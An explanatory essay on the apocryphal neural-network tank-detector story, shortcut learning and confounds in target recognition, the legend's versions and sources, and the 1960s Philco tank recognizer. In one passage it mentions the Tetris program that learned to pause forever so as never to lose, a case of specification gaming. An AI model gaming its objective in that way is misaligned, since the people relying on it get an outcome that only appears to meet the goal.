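# The tank-detector story and real background shortcuts in target recognition

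## How a recognizer can pass its test without recognizing the target

In the best-known version of the tank-detector story, a cautionary tale about machine learning, researchers train a neural network for the US Army to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network sorts every test photograph correctly but does no better than guessing on the Army's own pictures. The researchers' photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

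Nobody has found a source for the tank-detector story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of it from several decades, concludes that it probably never happened, and the AI Incident Database's *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* entry labels it "potentially apocryphal". But researchers have documented similar faults in real recognizers. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to name vehicles in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are images of the ground made by a moving radar. The network got 96.8% right on unseen images from the training scenes and 22.8% on new scenes.

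### Images, weights and a score

A recognizer is a system that assigns a class to an object in an image, such as "tank", "no tank" or the name of one vehicle. Programmers once wrote the rules for these systems by hand, but today they mostly train them on examples. They label each image with the right answer and give the program the image as a grid of numbers. The program combines those numbers using many adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. During training, a procedure compares each answer with the label and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of these shifts, the weights amount to a decision rule that nobody wrote and that is hard to work out by inspecting them.

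Labels are the only guidance in this procedure. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the example of a network trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

To check the rule, engineers usually set aside part of the collection before training, typically at random, and count how many of those unseen images the recognizer gets right. The score on this held-out test is meaningful only when compared with the chance level, the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

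The target is the object the recognizer is meant to identify. Everything else in the image is background, which radar engineers call clutter. Context is background that carries information about the target. For example, fresh tracks leading into a wood make a tank there more likely. A confound is a condition, such as weather or site, that differs between the classes because of how the images were collected. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but fails when conditions change. Confounds create shortcuts, which a given recognizer may or may not use.

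*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich's account of building a recognizer for 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held one class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day, so they were confounded with class. The recognizer did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, a picture of which pixels most influenced its answers, showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

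"Confounder" has two meanings in the technical literature. In the study of causes, it means a common cause of two things. In the tank story, that would be the photography schedule, which determined both when tanks were in front of the camera and what the sky looked like. Many machine-learning papers use the word loosely for the shortcut itself. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* advises against this looser use. It also separates links created by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from links that exist in the world anyway, such as waterbirds spending more time on water.

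### The sunny-day calculation

Suppose someone takes 200 photographs, 100 with a tank and 100 without, and the sun is out in 90 of the tank photographs and 10 of the empty ones. A rule that looks only at the weather, labeling sunny photographs "tank" and cloudy ones "no tank", is right about 90 photographs in each group. It scores 180 out of 200, or 90%.

If the collection is split at random into a training half and a test half, the 100 test photographs will include about 45 sunny tanks and 45 cloudy empty scenes, so the rule will again score about 90%. In roughly 19 random splits out of 20, the score will fall between 86% and 94%.

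When a test has equal numbers of tank and empty photographs, a rule that labels sunny photographs "tank" and all others "empty" has an accuracy of ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, where *a* is the share of tank photographs with sun and *b* is the share of empty photographs with sun. The accuracy depends only on the difference between the two shares.

| Source of the test photographs | Tank photographs with sun | Empty photographs with sun | Score of "sunny means tank" |
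|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of the original collection | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| New collection, weather unrelated to tanks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New collection, sun every day | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| New collection, relation reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% |

When every day is sunny, the rule answers "tank" to everything and is right half the time, because half the images contain tanks. In the reversed case it is right only 10% of the time, so flipping every answer would give 90% accuracy.

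The random split cannot expose the fault because it puts sunny tanks and cloudy empty scenes in both halves in roughly the same proportions. Any link between weather and tanks in the training half therefore also appears in the held-out half. More photographs from the same days would not help. With 20,000 instead of 200, the held-out score would still be near 90%, with less random variation.

The held-out test can even give the wrong recognizer a higher score. A system that detects tanks might get only 85% right because camouflage sometimes defeats it, so it would score below the sunshine rule's 90% on the held-out half. On photographs where weather and tanks are unrelated, it would still get 85%, while the sunshine rule would get 50%. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved for a family of regression models that relying on a cue with no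 causal connection to the answer can improve the score on data from the same source.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to shuffling the data, which they called "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us." Their example is MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would be similar. The mixing discarded evidence of what stays stable from one writer to the next.

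One alternative to pooling photographs from different collections is to keep them separate. Suppose 90% of Monday's tank photographs and 10% of its empty-field photographs are sunny, while Tuesday's shares are 80% and 20%. A rule that labels every sunny photograph a tank scores 90% on Monday and 80% on Tuesday, and the difference suggests that the rule depends on something about the day. If the two days are pooled and shuffled, the rule scores 85% in both training and testing, which hides that difference. But a new collection exposes the confound only to the extent that it weakens the link between sunshine and tanks. If the second photographer also shoots tanks in the sun and empty fields under cloud, the rule passes again.

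Arjovsky and colleagues also built a laboratory counterpart out of colored digits, and *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on the same problem, gives the proportions. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses shape perfectly scores only 75% on any of the sets. They then color the digits so that a green digit has a 90% chance of carrying the label "5–9" in one training set, an 80% chance in another, and a 10% chance in the test set. A rule based only on color therefore averages 85% in training but scores 10% on the test set. Training that rewards only accuracy favors color, and the ordinarily trained network did score below chance on the test set, where the link between color and label is reversed.

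Dietterich concluded from the insect case that one should always randomize, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for". The photography itself needs to be randomized. If the students had photographed the specimens in random order, the bubbles would have been unrelated to the classes. Randomly splitting the photos into training and test sets afterwards does not remove that link.

### Memorizing, confounds and unfamiliar conditions

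People who retell the tank story often run together faults that have different symptoms and different cures.

A network with enough weights can memorize the answer to each training photograph without learning anything that applies to new ones. Engineers call this overfitting, and they use a held-out test to catch it. In the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 telling, the researchers hold back 100 of their 200 photographs to rule out memorizing, and the network gets all 100 right. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that in some other tellings the network fails on the held-back photographs, and the storyteller treats this as the same problem. It is a different problem, because a rule based on the weather would also work on held-back photographs from the same days.

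A random split can fail to detect even memorization. If a collection contains near-duplicates, the split will put some in the training set and some in the test set, so a recognizer can get test images right by memorizing the training images. Radar images of one vehicle from neighboring angles are almost identical, so Shaya avoids re-splitting them at random.

A recognizer that learns a confound, such as weather that differs between photos with and without tanks, has found a real pattern. The pattern holds across the whole collection, so it also works on held-out images. The recognizer fails once the link between weather and tanks changes.

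A recognizer can also fail in unfamiliar conditions when its training images contain no confound. Suppose the photographer mixed sun and cloud evenly across both classes but took every picture in summer woodland, and the network learned to find tanks by their outline. It may still fail badly in January, with snow on the hulls, because the training images contained no snow. This kind of failure is well measured in radar, where Shaya's networks scored above 80% at a viewing angle they had trained on and averaged 26% at angles 45° away.

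A recognizer's accuracy can drop on new images because it learned a confound or because the conditions are unfamiliar. Telling these apart requires looking at what the new images contain. In the tank story, the network had already seen many sunny and cloudy scenes, and only their pairing with tanks was new. On a test set of summer woodland with tanks spread evenly over sunny and cloudy days, a recognizer that relied on weather would fail, while one that had learned tank outlines would be unaffected. The fixes also differ, because adding snow pictures to the training set helps the recognizer that uses outlines but doesn't help the one that uses weather unless the added pictures also break the link between weather and tanks.

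A network can also combine a shortcut with memorization. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) found in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that networks often learn a simple explanation that fits most of the data and memorize the exceptions. In the sunny-day example, the training half has about 90 photographs that fit the weather rule and about 10 that don't. A network that applies the rule to the 90 and memorizes the 10 gets a perfect training score, so training no longer pushes it to learn to recognize tanks. Its held-out score is still about 90%. To an engineer, 100% in training and 90% on held-out images looks like mild, ordinary overfitting.

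### The term "shortcut learning"

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the general pattern its present name, shortcut learning. It lists the "tank legend" among the older labels for the pattern, along with the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language.

Their definition narrows the set of possible decision rules in steps. Only some rules classify the training images correctly. Only some of those also classify the held-out images correctly, and the rest are overfitted. Of the rules that get both sets right, those that fail on images that differ systematically from the training collection are shortcuts, and those that still work include the rule the builders intended.

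Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere, because it had learned position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People prefer the shape rule, but nothing in the training data marks it as the right one. The network's design also mattered. They noted that a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

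Researchers are still working out why training so often settles on a shortcut when a better rule is available. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives two common explanations: the shortcut is often simpler to learn, and it is often the less noisy signal. Sky brightness, for example, is easier to measure than a half-hidden turret. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on a simple logical task with a shortcut added. The shortcut competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when it matches the label as closely as possible. The tank story describes such a case, since every tank was photographed under cloud and every empty field in sun, but a proof about a toy task may not apply to photographs.

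The idea has changed little since 2020, but the terms for it have multiplied. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complained that separate research communities study the same failure under different names and seldom cite one another. They also restated the sunny-day problem in general terms, noting that validation and test images often contain the same accidental correlations as the training images, so scores stay high until deployment.

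*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (November 2026) gives a formal definition that divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, but not during deployment, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks. For the tank photographs, a viewer who has already studied every visible bit of hull still gains something by checking the sky, but only in the original collection. Taken strictly, the definition covers the 50% case but not the 10% case, because the sky is still informative when its relation to the answer is reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues used a looser test that covers both cases, in which a correlation is spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

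## The tank story and its versions

The oldest known printed version of the tank story is by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, in *What artificial experts can and cannot do* (1992). In their telling, the Army decided "in the early days of the perceptron", a neural network of the late 1950s, to train a network to recognize tanks partly hidden in woods. Its researchers took pictures of a wood without tanks and then of the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees. The trained network sorted the pictures correctly, including those the researchers had kept out of training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, but the network could not tell which of these had tanks behind the trees. Finally someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the empty wood on a cloudy day and the wood with tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned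 to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

The brothers introduced this as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Connectionism is the attempt to produce intelligence with networks of simple connected units. In the same year, Hubert Dreyfus retold the story in nearly the same words in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), but he left out "the legend of", so the book presents the Army project as real. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who went looking for the source, pointed out the missing words in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Dreyfus's book also describes the Army taking its tank pictures "on a later day", which makes the change of weather easier to believe. Neither the brothers' text nor the book cites a source.

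The story was circulating slightly earlier. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen reports a similar telling in a BBC documentary series on the history of computers and dates the episode to November 8, 1991. A streaming catalog dates the episode, Palfreman's *The Thinking Machine* (1991), to December 7 and lists Hubert Dreyfus among the people interviewed. Neither date was a Sunday, but the Centre for Computing History's page on the series, under its British title *The Dream Machine*, says it aired on Sunday evenings in November and December. In any case, the broadcast is only slightly older than the article, and the teller was probably the same man, Dreyfus.

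Two recollections go back further. Chris Brew wrote in 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984, "with pigeons instead of neural nets". An anonymous reader told Branwen they had heard it from a lecturer on a master's course in 1990. Both are decades-old memories, so they are weak evidence for a date.

### Eight tellings

Branwen's essay collects more than twenty versions, and the table lists eight of them. Besides the Dreyfus brothers and Yudkowsky, the tellers are Fernando Pereira, who posted to RISKS, an internet digest about the hazards of computers; the programmer Neil Fraser, on a personal website in 1998; a computer science lecturer at Rice University; Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in a recorded interview; a Reddit user who claimed to remember the affair from the 1980s; and Tomaso Poggio, director of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, in the *New York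 Times*.

| Teller | Year | What the photographs showed | False cue | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus | 1992 | A wood with and without half-hidden tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun, empty wood under cloud) | New pictures of the same wood |
| Pereira | 1994 | Scenes with and without tanks, some well camouflaged | Average brightness of the image | Chance-level score on the client's new images |
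| Fraser | 1998 | 100 scenes of tanks behind trees, 100 of trees alone | Color of the sky (tanks under cloud) | Random answers on new photographs for the Pentagon |
| Rice University lecture | 2002 | Friendly tanks and enemy tanks | Photo quality (glamour shots against fuzzy spy photos) | Robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | 100 scenes of camouflaged tanks, 100 of forest | Weather (tanks under cloud) | Chance-level score in the Pentagon's own tests |
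| Minsky | 2011 | A forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Film development, which left one roll darker | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Reddit user | 2015 | NATO tanks in northern Germany | Trees | Poor results in other terrain |
| Poggio | 2017 | American tanks and Russian tanks | Brightness (American tanks in sun) | Analysts noticed later |

The network's task differs between versions. In some it has to find a tank, in others it has to tell one side's tanks from the other's, and in N. Katherine Hayles's 2006 telling it has to distinguish real tanks from plywood cutouts. The weather in the tank photos also varies, from sunny in the Dreyfus brothers' version to cloudy in Fraser's and Yudkowsky's.

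The versions do not all describe the same failure. Most tellers describe an accident of the photography schedule that has nothing to do with where tanks are found. The Reddit user's network had instead learned to recognize the forest. In a controlled check the user reported, other vehicles parked in the same forest scored as highly as tanks, while tanks in the open desert did not register. This was a crude background swap, a test that keeps the target and changes its surroundings, or the reverse. Of all the versions, this one comes closest to the failures that researchers have since measured in radar images, but its source is an anonymous post about events some thirty years earlier.

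### What the tellers used it to prove

Dreyfus wanted to show that networks lack common sense. A network generalizes if it gives the same answer to new inputs of the same type, but someone has to decide what counts as the same type. The designer has tanks in mind, but the network sorts by shadow and could be said to have generalized perfectly well to a type the designer never intended. "After all, detecting shadows is just as legitimate as detecting tanks," Dreyfus wrote, adding that people would still call a device stupid if it could not learn their categories. Dreyfus concluded that a network must share our commonsense understanding of the world to generalize as we do. The article had set a stricter condition, that the network have the same size, architecture, initial connections and "socialization" as a human brain.

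The obvious engineering reply is to restrict in advance what the network can learn. Dreyfus thought this would work for toy problems, but that the intelligence would then be the designer's and would fail wherever the context changed in a way the designer had not foreseen.

The first half of this argument has held up, and Geirhos and colleagues made much the same point in 2020 with their example of stars and moons. The second half has done badly. Dreyfus wrote that connectionism was getting "its deserved chance to fail", but networks with no body or upbringing have since become very good at recognizing objects in photographs, including photographs from collections they were not trained on.

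Fraser drew a different moral, that nobody can see how a network reaches its answers. In his version, the scientists lock half the photographs in a vault, the Pentagon orders a fresh set, the answers come out random, and for a long time nobody can work out why. Fraser thought any trained network with "more than a few dozen neurons" was practically impossible to understand, and said this was why investors hesitated to trust networks with the stock market. A computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur, first published in 2003, has the same plot and moral but puts the limit at 10 to 20 neurons.

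But in Fraser's story, someone solves the mystery by looking at the photographs and noticing the sky, without needing to understand the network. In a USS Clueless blog post (2001), an analyst examines the inside of the network and finds that it associates shadows with NATO tanks and their absence with Warsaw Pact tanks. That version supports the opposite lesson, that understanding the network helps. Real cases have also gone this way, as when a saliency map exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

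Yudkowsky used the story to argue that a network can learn a concept its researchers did not have in mind, since the photographs fit both "tank" and "cloudy day". He called this one of the most fundamental problems of supervised learning, meaning training on labeled examples, and of AI as a whole, and used the story again in several essays on the dangers of advanced AI. The story supports his lesson better than Fraser's, because his depends only on the weather matching the labels in the photographs, not on how baffled the engineers were.

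In a post to a discussion headed "neural redlining", Pereira argued that the same problem affects any decision model trained from data, including Bayesian models and decision trees, not just neural networks. How to evaluate such models, let alone certify them or give them legal standing, was still an open question. Pereira then asked whether the tank incident had actually happened or was only "urban folklore".

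Poggio's use was the most pointed, in a *Times* article on a study by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, whose program inferred sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Another researcher quoted in the article had found that gay people tended to post higher-quality photos on dating sites, so a program might be sorting by photo quality instead of faces. Kosinski and Wang said they had gone to great lengths to exclude such confounds. The tank story added no evidence to the dispute, but it quickly showed newspaper readers what the dispute was about.

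### Branwen's case that it is a legend

Branwen looked for a primary source because the story would have made a good example for AI safety. After more than five years of searching, Branwen and several others had not found one.

The case against the story rests first on its sourcing. Most tellers cite nobody, and those who do tend to cite Dreyfus or another recent source, which leads no further back. A 1994 tutorial on analyzing mass spectra credited the BBC program *Horizon*, and a 2000 textbook repeated the tutorial almost word for word. In Branwen's experience, a real story leaves at least a hint of an obscure original. Branwen compares it with another AI legend, that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop claimed one student could solve computer vision in a summer. Later tellers of that legend distorted a real document, a 1955 proposal that ten people working for two months could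 make a "significant advance".

In the interview, Minsky first described a perceptron, built by a friend in Italy, that distinguished Bach chorales from students' exercises. Looking through the scores, Minsky noticed that the notes in a bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets, and the friend confirmed that the machine had used them. Minsky told the tank story within the same few minutes, but could offer only "one of our research institutions" as its source, with no names or date.

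The versions also contradict one another. The events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The camera is on the ground, in an aircraft or on a satellite. The fault is discovered within hours, during a demonstration for officers, or after robot tanks have started shooting. Branwen lists thirteen such questions and concludes that almost every detail that could vary does vary. The story also resembles an urban legend. It has a moral, the US military's involvement lends it authority, it gains oddly exact details in retelling, and people mostly report hearing it in a class or at a conference.

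The missing source is a stronger argument against the story than the contradictory details. People garble true stories too, as they did with Dartmouth, so the contradictions mainly show that the tellers were not working from a shared document. The source, however, is still missing after many people have looked for it. Secrecy could explain this, since the Army did classify the reports on an early tank recognizer built at the company Philco, but Branwen replies that half a century should have brought spin-off projects, other reports or declassified files. Branwen suggests that the story may have started with a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a talk in the 1960s, about whether a network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

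Kaufman had reached the same conclusion two years earlier, on weaker grounds. The reasons were that the earliest sources called the story a legend, that it lets listeners feel smarter than experts, and that nobody from the supposed project had come forward. Kaufman had also assumed that the events could only have happened in the five or ten years before 1992. In 2017 a reader sent a 1964 paper about recognizing tanks, and Kaufman withdrew that assumption.

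The essay's summary says the story "probably never happened", while the body calls it "definitely not real as usually told". Both descriptions are defensible if the second rules out only the usual version. No evidence supports that version's details, such as the 200 photographs, the vault and the embarrassed Pentagon. Nobody can rule out that some forgotten contractor once made a smaller mistake of the same kind, and Dietterich's insect example shows how easy it is to make.

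### An incident with no event

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 29* entry records the story as an actual event. It lists the United States Government as the alleged developer, deployer and victim, and gives the incident date as September 20, 2011, marked as not an estimate. Branwen gives the same date for an online comment by Thom Blake, who said the story was "probably apocryphal". An automatic classifier filed the case under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals, a label that fits poorly because the program in the story only sorts photographs by weather.

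The entry is based on three reports. The main one is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay arguing that the incident did not happen. Another is about a conference talk on AI disasters, and its excerpt describes a simulated space mission. The third is a 2022 notice listing former incidents that the editors had reclassified as "issues".

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), by the database's editors McGregor, Paeth and Lam, defines the two categories the database uses. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. An issue is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The tank story fits neither category well. It describes a past event, so it is not a harm that has yet to occur, and it qualifies as an incident only because the definition requires an allegation rather than proof. In 2026 the story's page still listed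 an incident number, a date and a victim, so a simple count of the database's entries would include it.

### Whether to go on telling it

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story. Discussion of AI already relies too much on fiction, and listeners can't learn from a myth how common or serious the problem is. A myth also doesn't help people who build diagnostic tools, because they need real failures to test their tools on. Branwen also worries that the story makes people complacent by making neural networks look like toys that break in funny ways, whose failures a sharp-eyed colleague will spot by glancing at the photographs.

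Branwen would also rather have people retell cases in which a system pursues the wrong goal, such as the program that learned to pause *Tetris* forever so as never to lose. Branwen argues that the problem of biased training data tends to limit itself, because the mistakes a system makes in use can serve as new training examples. A system pursuing the wrong goal gets worse as it gets more capable, and better data will not fix it. But self-correction depends on somebody noticing the mistakes and labeling them, and a recognizer that sits unused until a war starts gets very little such feedback.

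Branwen also argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail as the one in the story did. The argument dates from about 2017 and concerns networks that sort pictures by overall brightness:

- Engineers usually standardize pixel values before training, which tends to remove differences in brightness.
- They also train on altered copies of each picture, some brighter, darker, cropped or tinted, so brightness stops being a reliable cue.
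- Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, are built to pick up edges and shapes.
- Most projects start from a network already trained on a million or more varied pictures. No cheap trick works across a thousand classes photographed by thousands of people.
- Engineers can look at what the network responds to. Henderson and Rothe did so in 2017, citing Yudkowsky's version as their motive, and found that covering the sky in a tank picture did not bother a standard network, while covering the treads did.
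- Military users will want to know where in the picture the tank is, and a brightness detector cannot tell them.

This is a good list for dealing with sunny-day brightness, though the first item works only if the engineer standardizes each picture separately. Subtracting one average computed over the whole collection, which is also common, leaves a dark photograph darker than a bright one. The list does much less against the other cues in the table. Brightening and cropping do not change a forest background into a desert one, and edge detectors pick up tree trunks as readily as gun barrels. Starting from a well-trained network helps, but later training can still reward whatever separates the classes in a small, lopsided collection. The two diagnostic steps at the end of the list would also catch these cues if someone carried them out.

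For broader evidence, Branwen cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained recognizers on one photo collection and tested them on another. A car recognizer's score fell from 57% to 36%. None of the recognizers fell close to zero, which Branwen reads as a sign that they had learned something real about cars. That is fair for large collections of web photographs, but collections of military vehicles are usually small and come from a few sites. Shaya's radar network, which got most images from new scenes wrong, is therefore the more relevant comparison for a tank detector.

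Most people who retell the story know that it is doubtful. Fraser wrote that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter". The 2014 blog post *What exactly do Artificial Neural Networks learn?* calls it "a perfect illustration" even if untrue. David Gerhard, in a 2003 report on detecting musical pitch, thought it still described a real difficulty with networks. James Bridle tells it at length in the book *New Dark Age*, concedes that it is "probably apocryphal", and keeps it because it raises the question of what we can know about what a machine knows. Bridle answers that machine intelligence will be "ultimately inscrutable" to us.

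The defense works when the story is used as a thought experiment, since the sunny-day arithmetic holds whether or not anybody ever built the network. But a thought experiment cannot show that such failures are common, or that they baffle experts for long. Fraser and Bridle rely on the bafflement, which is one of the invented parts. The story also does not seem to protect people much from making the mistake. Dietterich called the insect error "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". If he already knew the story when the photographing began, it did not prevent the error.

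Real examples can also turn into legends. A 2017 blog post described a network that had accidentally learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow, but the researchers had deliberately made that classifier flawed to test a diagnostic tool. Still, there are enough documented cases to replace the tank story, and some recent authors use them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an October 2026 paper on the explanations that models produce about models, cites two in its section on precedents. One is the horse Clever Hans, whom the psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed in the 1900s by using questioners who did not know the answers. The other is an image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. Branwen adds that this classifier was of an older type, and that a neural network tested on the same pictures relied on the horse itself.

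## The Army's tank recognizer at Philco and Fredkin's question

In 1962 engineers at Philco, an electronics company in Pennsylvania, started work on a machine to find tanks in aerial photographs. Their customer was a US Army laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen suspects that the tank story grew out of this project.

Three of the engineers, T. J. Harley, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, wrote most of what the public knows about it. Kanal and Randall described an experimental recognizer in 1964. In *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening* (1968), all three explained what a working machine would have to do. Agrawala reprinted the 1968 paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

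### Six billion decisions per photograph

Reconnaissance aircraft brought back more film than photo interpreters had time to study. Harley, Kanal and Randall wanted a machine to assist the interpreters, not replace them, by picking out the few frames worth studying. They called this job screening. Machines seemed suited to it because they work fast and don't get bored. The hardest part was detecting small objects such as armored vehicles, aircraft and artillery.

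They assumed that one frame covers a square of ground 1,000 feet on a side and shows details down to one foot, which gives a million picture elements. A vehicle with a small margin around it fills 12 by 25 feet, or 300 elements. Because a vehicle could be anywhere in the frame and point in any direction, the machine has to try every position in 60 orientations. It has to repeat this for each kind of target, and they assumed 100 kinds, so the total is six billion decisions per frame.

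They would accept one false alarm in every hundred frames, so the machine had to make fewer than two false alarms per trillion decisions. They also wanted it to catch 95% of the targets in plain view. Harley, Kanal and Randall wrote that a result of 90%, 95% or even 99.9% correct, which other researchers were proud of, usually showed that a technique did not suit the problem.

Speed was the other obstacle. A computer that handled one element per microsecond, in sequence, would need about 21 days for a single frame. An optical system, which uses light to compare the whole frame with a reference pattern at once, would need an hour and forty minutes. The Philco engineers preferred an electronic design, in which a scanner would read the film line by line into a short-term store so that many detectors could examine a tank-sized window simultaneously. They estimated that this would take six seconds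 a frame, or twelve with the overlapping scans they recommended. Even at six seconds, the film from one hour of flying would take ten hours to process.

### Two levels of threshold units

The 1964 recognizer was much smaller than this. Liu (2024) summarizes its design in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*. A Laplacian filter reduced a grayscale photograph to a 32-by-32 grid of 0s and 1s. The grid fed 24 threshold units, and their outputs fed one more unit, which classified the photograph as "tank" or "no tank".

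A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total passes a set level and 0 otherwise. According to Kanal's 1991 account, each first-level unit received input from only one part of the picture, and these parts overlapped. Each of these units responds to a local feature, such as a piece of outline, and the final unit's output depends on which features are present.

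Harley, Kanal and Randall explained that they split the work this way because the Army had few photographs of enemy vehicles. A single rule covering all 300 elements of a target needs 300 weights, and a rule that also takes account of pairs of elements needs about 45,000. Estimating that many weights from a few dozen pictures would mostly fit noise. In their example, they divided the target area into 27 overlapping blocks of 5 by 6 elements. Each block's unit then needs only 30 weights, and they could estimate these from the same few photographs for every block. A separate set of photographs supplies the 27 weights of the final unit. By their reckoning, this is about as hard as fitting one rule to a target of 57 elements.

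Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known learning machine of the time, learned its weights by making a small correction after each mistake. The Philco team computed most or all of its recognizer's weights in one step from statistics of the whole set of photographs. It used linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to a 1936 paper by the statistician R. A. Fisher that Agrawala also reprinted. This method chooses the weights that put the average score of the tank pictures as far as possible from that of the other pictures, relative to how much the scores vary within each group.

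If the elements vary independently, the weight of each element is the difference between its averages in the two groups, divided by its variance within a group. Suppose an element on the edge of the hull is 1 in 80% of tank pictures and 20% of the others. The difference is 0.6 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the weight is 3.75. An element that is 1 in half the pictures of both groups gets a weight of zero.

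Harley, Kanal and Randall saw no reason to train such a machine step by step. They argued that if all the photographs are available at the start, repeated corrections can do no better than a single calculation. The argument is sound for units like theirs, whose weights can be computed directly, but not for later networks with several layers of trainable units. By 1991 Kanal was writing that these networks had "returned to dominate research in pattern recognition".

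Liu writes that the final unit learned its weights by the perceptron's trial-and-error rule, but Kanal remembered statistical methods at every level. Kanal also remembered two levels above the feature units, where Liu shows one. Liu was summarizing the 1964 paper and Kanal was looking back almost thirty years, so Liu is more likely to be right about the recognizer in that paper. Kanal may have been thinking of other versions.

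Computing the weights would not have protected Philco from a confound. Suppose the tank pictures were taken on sunny days, and some element falls on the edge of a tree's shadow in 90% of the tank pictures and 10% of the others. The difference is 0.8 and the variance is 0.09, so the formula gives this element a weight of about 8.9, more than twice that of the hull. Trial-and-error training on the same pictures would also give the shadow too much weight.

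### What the Laplacian removes

In their first report on the project, in 1962, Harley and four colleagues had already chosen the Laplacian filter to deal with differences in lighting. It replaces each picture element with four times its own value minus the values of its four neighbors. The result is zero on evenly lit, uniform ground and nonzero where brightness changes abruptly, so the filter detects edges. They wrote that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale" and also removes gradual changes across a picture, which they thought mattered little for screening.

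| Patch of the photograph | Center | Four neighbors | Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright spot on darker ground | 120 | 100 each | 480 − 400 = 80 |
| The same patch with 50 added everywhere | 170 | 150 each | 680 − 600 = 80 |
| The same patch with every value doubled | 240 | 200 each | 960 − 800 = 160 |
| Uniform ground under cloud | 100 | 100 each | 400 − 400 = 0 |
| Uniform ground in sun, just outside a shadow | 150 | 150, 150, 150 and 90 | 600 − 540 = 60 |

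Adding 50, or any other constant, to every brightness value leaves the filtered picture unchanged, because the center has a weight of 4 and the neighbors' weights sum to −4. A recognizer that receives only the filtered picture therefore gets the same input whether the whole photograph is printed lighter or darker.

Stronger real sunlight multiplies the values instead of adding to them, because a surface reflects a roughly fixed share of the light that falls on it. Doubling the light on a patch therefore raises its result from 80 to 160. The effect depends on the machine's cutoff for turning the result into a 0 or a 1. With a cutoff at zero, both patches become 1. With a cutoff at 100, the dim patch becomes 0 and the bright one becomes 1, so the output carries some information about brightness. Film reduces the problem because, over much of its range, it darkens in proportion to the logarithm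 of the exposure, which turns multiplication back into addition.

Shadow edges, however, remain after the Laplacian, as the last two rows of the table show. Bare ground gives zero everywhere under cloud, but in the sun a tree's shadow leaves a line of large values along its edge, and a sunny wood has many such lines. The Laplacian removes most of what distinguishes one stretch of ground from another but keeps edges, so shadow edges make up a larger part of the recognizer's input than of the photograph.

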